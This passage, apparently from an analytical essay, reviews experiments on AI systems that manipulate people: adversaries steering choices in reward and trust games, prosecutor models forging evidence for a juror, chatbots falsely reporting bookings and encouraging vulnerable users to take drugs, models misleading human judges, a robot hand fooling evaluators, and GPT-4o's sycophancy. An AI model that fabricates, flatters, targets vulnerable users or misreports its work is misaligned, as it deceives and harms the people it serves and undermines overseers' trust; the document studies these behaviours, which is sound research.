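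Another simulated player tended to try the other option once, get nothing, and go back to the target on the next trial. The adversary placed the other option's reward on that next trial, just after the player had switched back. Every reward it announced was real, so it misled the player only by choosing what the player saw. It had no examples of this trick to copy, because nobody had tried to steer the 484 people that way.

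These tactics were specific to human habits. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. That adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that stood in for people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on that network reached only 55% against Q-learning. When Dan and Loewenstein optimised reward schedules for the wrong model of the chooser, simulated choosers picked the target 52% or 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

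People who started from a psychological idea have done about as well as the trained adversary. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-designed algorithm based on the guess that regular patterns attract people. It rewarded choices of the target at lengthening, predictable intervals and suspended the pattern whenever a person strayed. In the competition, people chose its target 69.8% of the time. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they do not show which method is better, but they do show that a search with no psychological theory can do about as well as a method based on a successful theory.

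Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured how many rewards participants lost by being steered. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards, while the rest averaged 24.6. Each reward was worth a cent, so the difference was about three cents. People have little reason to be suspicious when they have so little at stake and cannot ask anyone a question. Someone deciding about a pension might be harder to steer.

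Dezfouli and colleagues tried their method on two other tasks. One measured response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary could change only when the rare shapes appeared. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made people more alert. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, a modest increase from 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. Both groups excluded anyone with 32 or more errors.

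The other task was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the resulting sum. The adversary played the partner, after training on a model of 232 people who had received random repayments. Its own reward in each round was what it kept:

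reward = 3 × investment − repayment.

It played 209 new people and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It started with generous repayments, even to people who had invested very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Confidence tricksters also pay out small sums early to attract larger ones. The researchers rewarded another adversary for making the two players' total earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap in games with 155 people. It also built trust with high early repayments, but then used the larger investments to share the money fairly.

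### Does a model of people count as imagining them?

A defender of the objection could answer that these adversaries did have imagination, because they practised on simulated people. This is partly right if imagination means counterfactual simulation. The fitted network estimated what a person would do next after a given reward, in a vast number of situations that no real person had faced. But that simulation took place during training, and what the finished adversary still needs differs between the tasks.

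In the reward game, the network tracks the real person's choices and gives the adversary a summary of that person's history and a prediction of their next choice. The adversary then calculates a value for each of its four possible moves (a reward on both options, on neither, or on only one of the two) and makes the move with the highest value. Although it uses a prediction about the individual person, it does not simulate future trials, because training has already built their expected worth into those values.

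The adversary in the task with shapes receives only the number of the current trial and a count of the shapes already shown. It gets no information about how the person is responding, so those responses can't affect what it does. It still raised the number of errors by nearly a quarter. While in use, it exploited people without representing them at all.

Trial and error does not need a model of people if it has enough real people to practise on. The shop's program learns directly from its customers and contains no model of them. Dezfouli and colleagues used a model in place of a very large number of people because practising on people would have taken too long. One might say that their whole apparatus, including the network, imagined people and that the adversary used the results. Whether this is right depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, as with the recommender that engineers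 retrain every night.

The experiments do not show how much seeing a person's history helps, because the adversaries with and without this information played different games. Dan and Loewenstein made the comparison within one game by simulating the player with Q-learning. A common-sense schedule, with all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the others at the end, got the player to choose the target 55% of the time. The best fixed schedule they found raised this to 64%, and a program that reacted to the player's choices raised it to 70%. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on reacting to the player. Reacting may matter more with real people, who differ from one another more than copies of one algorithm do.

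These models are also unlikely to have a theory of mind. The network in the reward game had at most ten memory cells, and its only task was to predict which option a person would choose. One of its numbers may well have tracked something like the person's expectation of a reward from the left option, because this would improve the predictions. But the network could not predict what the person would do in a different game, or how they would answer if asked why they kept choosing left.

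A system may get only one chance to manipulate a person, but it can prepare using a model fitted to other people. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied people who made judgements with an AI system's help, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The system gave a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact about the person had counted. For each kind of judgement, Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of between 42 and 80 people. They then altered the explanations step by step to push the network's predicted decision in a chosen direction, such as "low income" whenever the person being judged was a woman.

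New participants who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw ordinary ones, although both groups received the same recommendations. They generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. Li and Yin had done all their searching on the model, so they didn't need to test explanations on participants first.

This preparation works only to the extent that the new people and situations resemble the old ones. An adversary may push people into situations that never arose in the original data, where the model's predictions are little better than guesses. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. They suggested that if a design failed on people, researchers could add the new results to the data, refit the model and try again. The process would then involve trial and error on people again, but with far fewer trials.

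### An adviser that planned when to mislead

Some systems also simulate the future while dealing with people. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) asked 25 teams of three university students to answer 25 trivia questions each, with help from an AI assistant. After discussing a question, each student divided influence points among the three students and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten questions, the assistant gave the correct answer 75% of the time. For the other fifteen, it worked against the team without the team's knowledge.

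In each of those rounds, the program behind the assistant chose between a right answer and a wrong one. A wrong answer could lower the team's score immediately, but it also reduced the team's trust, so later wrong answers would do less damage. To weigh these effects, the program used a model of how students shift their points after right and wrong answers. With 13 teams, this model was a neural network fitted to data on human teams. The program simulated five rounds ahead and chose the answer with the lowest expected score. With the other 12 teams, it used a formula adapted from earlier research, in which trust depends on how often an adviser has succeeded and failed.

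The neural network version significantly lowered the teams' scores (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a drop less than 1% of the time). Scores also fell with the formula, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). The formula had been worse at predicting how students would divide their points, which fits the earlier finding that steering people depends on an accurate model of them.

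This adviser clearly had counterfactual simulation, since it worked out what would follow from each possible answer before giving one. It decided when to mislead, but the researchers had written a fixed rule for choosing the false answer. The rule made a false answer agree with the team's most accurate member so far, provided that this person was wrong in that round.

The experiment does not show how much the planning achieved, because Musaffar and colleagues compared the later rounds with the teams' earlier ones and did not test an assistant that gave as many wrong answers at random moments. Some of the damage may have come simply from worse advice. The students learned to distrust the assistant and gave it fewer and fewer points, but too late to prevent the loss. The researchers expect such an attack to be largely ineffective in real life, because it needs an immediate and accurate record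 of who was right.

### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

The researchers in all these experiments set out to mislead people, but a system can also learn to mislead its trainers without anyone planning it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on goals that are hard to write down as a formula. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes the procedure. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal. These choices train a second program, the reward predictor, to estimate what people will prefer. The first program then learns by reinforcement to raise the predictor's estimate. People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

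One such program controlled a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand instead moved between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

DeepMind (2020) wrote that the program "learned to fool the human evaluator". This describes the result fairly, but the training can produce it without any aim of fooling anyone. While the program is still trying out movements, the hand will sometimes pass in front of the ball. From the camera's angle this looks like a grasp, so the evaluator prefers that clip. The predictor then gives higher scores to similar positions, and the program produces more of them. Hovering in front of a ball is easier than picking it up, so the program was likely to come across the false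 grasp sooner than a real one.

This process is the same as the shop's, with approval in place of sales. The system contained a model of the evaluator's choices, the reward predictor, but that model reproduced the evaluator's mistake. A liar keeps track of the difference between what is true and what the victim believes, whereas this system received the same score for a grasp that only looked right as for a real one.

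### Recommender systems

Recommender systems vary what they show, record how people respond, and show more of what did well. This alone does not make them manipulative, since someone who enjoys gardening videos might have asked for more of them. The worry is that a recommender might also change what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems trained to do well over a long period have a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

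An example with invented numbers shows why the period matters. Suppose a woman clicks on 30% of the cooking videos she is shown and 20% of the political ones, but would click on half of the political ones after seeing ten of them. Over the next ten videos, showing her only cooking videos would get three clicks, and showing her only political ones would get two. Over the next hundred, cooking would get 30 clicks and politics 47. A recommender trained on the longer total would get more clicks by making her more interested in politics.

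*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a standard Q-learning program found a strategy of this kind on a simulated media platform, where its recommendations changed what the simulated users preferred. The 2022 experiments on preference shifts also used simulated users. These results show that ordinary training can produce such a strategy if people's tastes respond to recommendations as the simulated users' tastes did, but they cannot show that real people's tastes respond that way.

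Measurements on real platforms are hard to interpret. If people click more over time, the system may have learned more about them, or their tastes may have changed. As *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out, the system may also have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Click records alone can't distinguish these explanations, so rising engagement is not evidence of manipulation and does not rule it out.

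Better evidence would require estimating how people's tastes would have developed without the recommender. A platform could randomly assign users to different recommenders and ask each group about its interests before and after. If the groups' interests diverged, the recommenders must have influenced them. The functional test of intent could then help show whether a system was changing tastes because this raised its reward.

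## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for belief change or approval?

The shop's program could only choose among messages that somebody had supplied, whereas a language model writes its own. Because the model picks each fragment of text partly at random, its attempts differ, and a reward can then make some of them more common.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a change in belief as the reward. They turned 1,221 criminal trials, held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game for two language models. One model played the prosecutor. It received a case summary and a numbered list of evidence, and had three rounds to argue for a conviction. The other model played a juror and could not see the list. After each round, it gave a probability that the defendant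 was guilty.

The prosecutors were two small models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion adjustable numbers, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. Its instructions made the juror either neutral, with a starting belief of 50%, or stubborn, with a starting belief of 10% and a demand for overwhelming evidence. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the prosecutor to raise this reward:

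reward = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f.

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and f is a score for following the required reply format. The instructions required the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward included no penalty for dishonest speeches.

Before training, the smaller model shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points on average and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both shifted it by 86 points, so a juror that began at 10% ended at about 96%. Over those steps, fabrications (factual claims that the evidence did not support, offered as evidence) rose from about one per game to more than six. They were more common against the stubborn juror. By the end of training, the smaller model made at least one false claim in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games against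 the neutral one.

In one case, two men were on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness or confession. The trained model wrote out its reasoning before each speech, and in that reasoning it named both gaps. It then cited two items that were not in the evidence. One was a note in a defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from the public house where the men had met, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

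The juror had just stated its doubt, so the model didn't have to infer the doubt to forge a note that answered it precisely. The note's precision therefore isn't clear evidence of planning.

The juror's instructions also made lying unusually easy, because they stated that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. A human juror would hear from a defence lawyer and could ask to see the note. The experiment therefore shows what this reward reinforces when the target cannot check what it is told.

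Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models outside the courtroom, without further training, as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient who wanted more energy. Both models made substantially more false claims in these roles than they had before training, and the larger model made more than twice as many.

### Which tactics moved the juror

To find out why training favoured fabrication, Wei and colleagues listed 42 persuasion tactics and classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned tactics included false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, threats, and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe or decide). The model that played the juror also labelled the tactics used in each game. People who reviewed its labels of misaligned tactics in 30 games agreed with 95% of them.

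The researchers then analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. They could not simply compare games that used a tactic with games that didn't, because a case with strong evidence makes every tactic look effective. Some models and instructions also produce better speeches than others. They therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and instructions, from both the juror's final belief and the record of which tactics appeared. They correlated what was left:

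rₖ = Corr(x̃ₖ, ỹ).

In this formula, x̃ₖ is how much more a game used tactic k than expected for that case and set-up, and ỹ is how much higher the juror's final belief was than expected. A positive rₖ means that greater use of the tactic was associated with larger shifts in belief.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations with larger shifts, but logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point for later judgements) were also correlated with them. If a sound argument and a forged note move the juror equally far, they earn the same reward. Wei and colleagues suggest that training then favours whichever effective behaviour is easiest to discover. Forgery may have an advantage because a model can invent a confession in any case, while a good argument depends on the available evidence.

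A correlation doesn't prove that the false claims themselves influenced the juror, because the speeches containing them may have been more forceful in other ways. However, training had increased the use of these same three tactics the most, which is some evidence that they raised the reward.

The list of misaligned tactics is also narrower than the working definition of manipulation. The tactics classed as acceptable include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and creating a sense of shortage. A prosecutor that stopped fabricating and frightened the juror instead would be counted as using no misaligned tactics.

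### Lies and mistakes

Wei and colleagues tested whether the trained models could tell that their claims were false, as a liar can. They collected fabricated claims from the beginning, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each was an accurate fact about the case. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they returned the model to the point in the game just before the claim had appeared, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the record. They counted a claim as deception if the model could recognise it as unsupported, and otherwise as a mistake, or "hallucination".

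The researchers found both. The models accepted some of the fabrications as true, and more often in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. But when the researchers tested different versions of the models on the same claims, the more heavily trained versions were worse at recognising the fabrications.

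The mistakes matter because they mislead people without any plan to deceive. A model that classes its own invention as true is not a manipulator on Noggle's 1996 account, because it does not class the belief it causes as faulty. The invention still misleads the juror, as the robot hand's false grasp misled its evaluator.

These questions are an imperfect test, because a model may answer "true" to stay consistent with its role. It may also recognise a claim as false when asked, without having used that knowledge while writing the speech. Wei and colleagues got better evidence by training new prosecutors for belief change and, at the same time, for telling real evidence from fabricated evidence. The new models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned tactics per game as the original ones. They come closer to lying than the original models, since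 they could recognise such claims as false and still made them.

### What reduced the fabrications

Instructions did little to reduce misaligned tactics. When Wei and colleagues gave the untrained prosecutors definitions of all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones, the number of misaligned tactics per game fell by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Training on examples helped more. The smaller model's misaligned tactics fell by 45% after it had imitated 614 games in which GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, played the prosecutor and used none of them, but training for belief change then reversed much of this improvement. In one game, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then relied on a nonexistent letter in its speech.

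Changing the reward worked better:

reward = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f − 0.3m,

where m is the number of misaligned tactics that the labelling model found in the game. A forged note that raised the juror's belief by 0.2 would now lose more than it gained. However, m counts each tactic only once per game, so a second forged note would cost nothing extra.

After 200 steps with this penalty, misaligned tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When training started from the GPT-5.4-mini examples, the reductions were 72% and 60%. Threats, commands and other coercive tactics declined more than false and distorted claims.

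Training the models to be honest limited how much more persuasive they became. With the penalty alone, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Adding the clean examples raised the gain to 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. In the case of the sailor's bag, the smaller model trained with both measures relied on the constable's real testimony, and the stubborn juror still reached 82% after two rounds. This shows that an effective argument was possible without the forged note, but the original reward did not favor it.

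### Training on approval

The earlier experiments used approval as the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely.

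In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users confided that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and liked replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. The model found these behaviours within a few rounds through ordinary random variation in its replies, although many of the behaviours went directly against its safety training.

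Real users would probably not all reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some users responsive to this encouragement. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were responsive, the model learned to encourage them to take drugs and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

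Targeting can get a model more approval than treating every user the same way. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and the other 20 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-ups, and giving everyone encouragement gets 20. A model that tells the groups apart can get all 1,000. It only has to link certain cues to certain replies, which doesn't require understanding why those 20 users are vulnerable. The targeting also appeared when the model's instructions did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

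Safeguards sometimes changed the form of the manipulation. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped claiming false successes and began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter caught less often. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

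Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate users without writing out any reasoning or plan during training. When the researchers asked for its reasoning afterwards, the model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often accepted deceiving users for their own good. These justifications might reveal a strategy, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at a reply.

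### Answers that convinced human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested trained models on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that produced the robot hand's false grasp. One of their models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a predictor trained either on people's judgements of similar answers or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

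Another model wrote computer programs. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a predictor, but they had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. These judges approved more answers after the models were trained, though the models had hardly become more accurate. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct.

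| Task and basis of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model had fabricated evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the fabrications were more convincing. In one answer about academic publishing, the trained model supported the wrong choice with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

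One program written by the trained model passed every test that its judge devised but only 27% of the full set. The trained model's incorrect programs were also more tangled and harder to read, so judges relied more on testing. The reward depended only on two automatic tests, so training cannot have selected the tangled code for confusing people. Training could have selected the other model's invented statistics for their effect on people, because that model's reward came from a predictor of human judgement.

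Short time limits made the judges easier to mislead, and the results might differ with experts who had more time. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct and kept the judging conditions the same, the models improved at their tasks and misled people much less often when they were wrong. Most of the effect therefore came from rewarding answers that looked correct.

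Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues trained. That model may have had no internal signal of its own errors, or the detector may have missed it.

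### The GPT‑4o update

Rewarding approval also went wrong in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

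The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. It did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward, so its account doesn't establish how much of the change the ratings caused.

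User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of such results. The company chose between two versions of a model much as the shop's program chooses between two emails.

Flattery that plays on people's emotions instead of giving them reasons fits the working definition of manipulation. The episode is evidence that rewarding a model for approval can favour such replies outside the laboratory, but OpenAI did not report whether the replies changed what users believed or did.

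### Programs in place of people

These systems mostly manipulated other programs. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, programs played the juror, the house buyer and the patient, and people only checked labels. Williams and colleagues also used simulated users, and considered a version with real users costly and ethically doubtful. Wen and colleagues tested people, and GPT‑4o had real users. The evidence that fabrications rise sharply under a reward for belief change therefore comes from simulated listeners, which may be gullible in ways that people are not.

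Even so, the results with people make the simulations more credible. The question-answering model in the study by Wen and colleagues learned from a predictor of human judgement, and the model's arguments later misled people it had never interacted with. Developers may also train persuasive systems on simulated listeners before deploying them to customers. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, a 2026 paper, proposes rewarding a persuading model after every turn for the change in a simulated listener's belief.

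The simulated users also need to resemble real ones in what they reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies. Across the datasets, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. This margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but it was 23 points when users of Chatbot Arena made moral or personal claims that were wrong. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the margin for such claims was slightly negative. Some people therefore reward flattery in some settings. That may be enough for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, if the model can tell who those people are.

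### Tactics borrowed from human text

Another objection is that language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including courtroom dramas, sales manuals and accounts of fraud. On this view, rewarding them only selects tactics that people with imagination had already invented.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, once the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier findings conflict. One study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict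 text, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models of that kind.

Training can still greatly increase a behaviour that is rare at the start. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy grows when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the original model's highly rewarded replies. A standard idealised description of such training shows how this can happen:

P_new(y) = P_old(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

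P_old(y) and P_new(y) are the probabilities of a reply y before and after training, R(y) is its reward, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets training change the model's probabilities more. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a forged confession, and such replies get 0.5 more reward than the rest. With β at 0.1, training raises their share to about 13%, and with β at 0.05, to about 96%. A reply that had zero probability before training would still have zero probability afterward.

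The prosecutors fit this description, since they already fabricated something about once per game before training. Forging a confession is also an old trick. The wording of the note about the sailor's clothes was probably new, because it fitted the facts of that case, but these experiments give little reason to think the models invented new kinds of manipulation.

This does not show that a manipulator must have imagination. Borrowed tactics show only that a system can manipulate people without being inventive, like the swindler with his borrowed script. The objection would have to be weakened to the claim that somebody once imagined the tactic, which still allows a machine with no imagination to manipulate people by using what they have written. Even the weaker claim has a counterexample in a narrow game, where the adversary learned to steer people's choices without any human text to borrow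 from.

Language models may also have learned from human writing to keep track of what people believe and want, because this makes it easier to predict what characters in a story will say or how a customer will answer a complaint. If they did, they have imagination in the sense of theory of mind, and the premise that no machine has imagination is false in that sense.

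## Do language models persuade by modelling the other person's mind?

A language model that persuades someone may have worked out what that person believes and wants, or it may have produced arguments that work on most people. A high success rate is consistent with both explanations, but the difference matters to premise 1 because producing arguments that work on most people doesn't require a theory of mind.

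The usual tests of theory of mind do not answer this question. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, somebody moves it to a box, and the person or model taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that one can answer correctly by assuming that people look where they last saw a thing, without considering what Sally believes. The test-taker also only watches the events. Moore and colleagues wanted to test planning theory of mind, which is finding out what someone believes and wants, and choosing actions to change those beliefs and desires.

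### A game of selective disclosure

In the game MindGames, a persuader and a target exchange typed messages about three proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario, about AI policy, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target has its own likes and dislikes and knows only five.

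Moore and colleagues arranged every game so that the target prefers C at first and would prefer B if it knew everything. It will choose A if it learns two particular facts and the persuader withholds the other two. In their worked example, the target likes safety, speed and public trust, but does not know that:

- A speeds up development;
- C reduces safety;
- B speeds up development;
- B increases public trust.

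The persuader should disclose the facts about A and C and keep quiet about B. Simple scoring shows why. The target adds up each proposal's effects on the things it cares about:

score = Σ vᵢeᵢ.

Here vᵢ is 1 if the target likes attribute i, −1 if the target dislikes it and 0 if the target does not care. The value eᵢ is 1 if the proposal raises that attribute, −1 if the proposal lowers it and 0 if the effect is absent or unknown. To complete the example with invented values, suppose that the target already knows that C speeds up development and that all the remaining effects are zero.

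| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Disclosing only the fact about A would leave A and C tied at 1, so a target that keeps its first choice in a tie would not switch.

A persuader who disclosed facts blindly would rarely win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the attempt, and five make no difference. If the persuader picks a fact at random n times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

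P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracket is the chance of then picking both necessary ones. The result peaks at only 7.5%, with six picks.

The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader sees a list of what the target knows and values. In the hidden version, the persuader has to find this out by talking to the target.

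### Playing against a bot

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that changed its choice only when the disclosed facts gave another proposal a higher score, so flattery and eloquence had no effect. It truthfully answered questions about what it knew or liked, but never volunteered anything. The persuader was either one of 124 people or o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025 and trained to reason through a problem before replying.

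In the revealed version, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden version, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and people won 29%.

The revealed version shows that o3 had some theory of mind. Given a list of the bot's beliefs and values, it worked out what to disclose and what to withhold about three times as often as people did. It failed in the hidden version, where it had to find out those beliefs and values itself. There it asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but disclosed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people. Five random disclosures would win about 7% of games, so o3 did roughly as well as if it had ignored the bot's answers.

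*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in an earlier model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which beat people in the revealed version and lost to them in the hidden one. The human results for the bot come from that study, so the improvement from o1-preview to o3 did not remove the gap.

### Playing against people

In the second and third experiments, people replaced the bot as targets. In the second, Moore and colleagues assigned each target a set of likes and dislikes and paid a dollar for choosing the proposal that best matched them. In the third, the targets followed their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games that each kind of persuader won.

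| Target | Version | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing assigned roles | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own opinions | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against human targets, o3's lead was statistically significant in the revealed version but not in the hidden one. Even a tie in the hidden version is a striking change from its failure against the bot, especially since o3 made little effort to learn about the people it was talking to. It asked role-players 0.4 questions per game and people with their own opinions 0.6, and it disclosed four or five facts per game to everyone. Human persuaders also asked people fewer questions than they asked the bot, so they too may have relied less on planning theory of mind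 when they could do without it.

To find out why people were easier to persuade, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each role-player. In the hidden version, o3's disclosures would have won over the bot in 2% of games, but they won over people in 51%. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% for the bot and 34% for people. Most of these wins therefore did not depend on finding exactly the right facts to disclose.

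Part of the explanation is that people were more obliging than the bot. When two proposals were equally good for them, they could choose the one the persuader wanted, while the bot stuck with its first choice. In 20% of games, the role-player's choice differed from the bot's but was just as good for the role-player, and in 19% it was better. People also volunteered what they cared about, for example by asking which plan would do most for the environment, so o3 didn't have to ask.

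Helpful targets cannot be the whole explanation. If o3 had used their hints to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too. Persuaders must also have done things that had no effect on the bot, such as changing what people valued. In one game, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which gave the target a reason to care less about such controls.

### How much the game can establish

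Moore and colleagues excluded many games from their experiments with human targets. Of 413 role-playing games, they excluded 47 that nobody finished and 182 in which the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, leaving 184. In the experiment on real opinions, similar exclusions reduced 422 games to 146, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 of them. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, o3 still did significantly better than people in the revealed version, but the gap between its hidden and revealed results was no longer significant.

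The bot was also an odd conversational partner, because it gave stock replies and never offered anything unasked. o3 may have failed for this reason, since language models learn mostly from text in which people try to help each other understand. Moore and colleagues list other possible causes, including trouble planning over several steps and mistakes by the program that sorted messages into questions and disclosures. They warn that behaviour of this kind does not identify the mechanism that produced it. The bot experiment therefore does not prove that o3 lacks planning theory of mind, though it gives no evidence that o3 has it.

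o3's success with people does not prove that it was not modelling them. A perceptive persuader can learn a lot from unprompted remarks, and would know that people respond to more than a list of facts. The experiments do show that a persuader which fails a strict test of planning theory of mind can still persuade people about as well as other people can.

Developers have released far more capable models since April 2025, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the game with a 2026 model. A newer model might ask better questions and use the answers.

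### Planting beliefs through actions

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for somewhat newer models on a task without conversation. The model received a list of beliefs to produce in characters in a simulated building. It could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a minibar.

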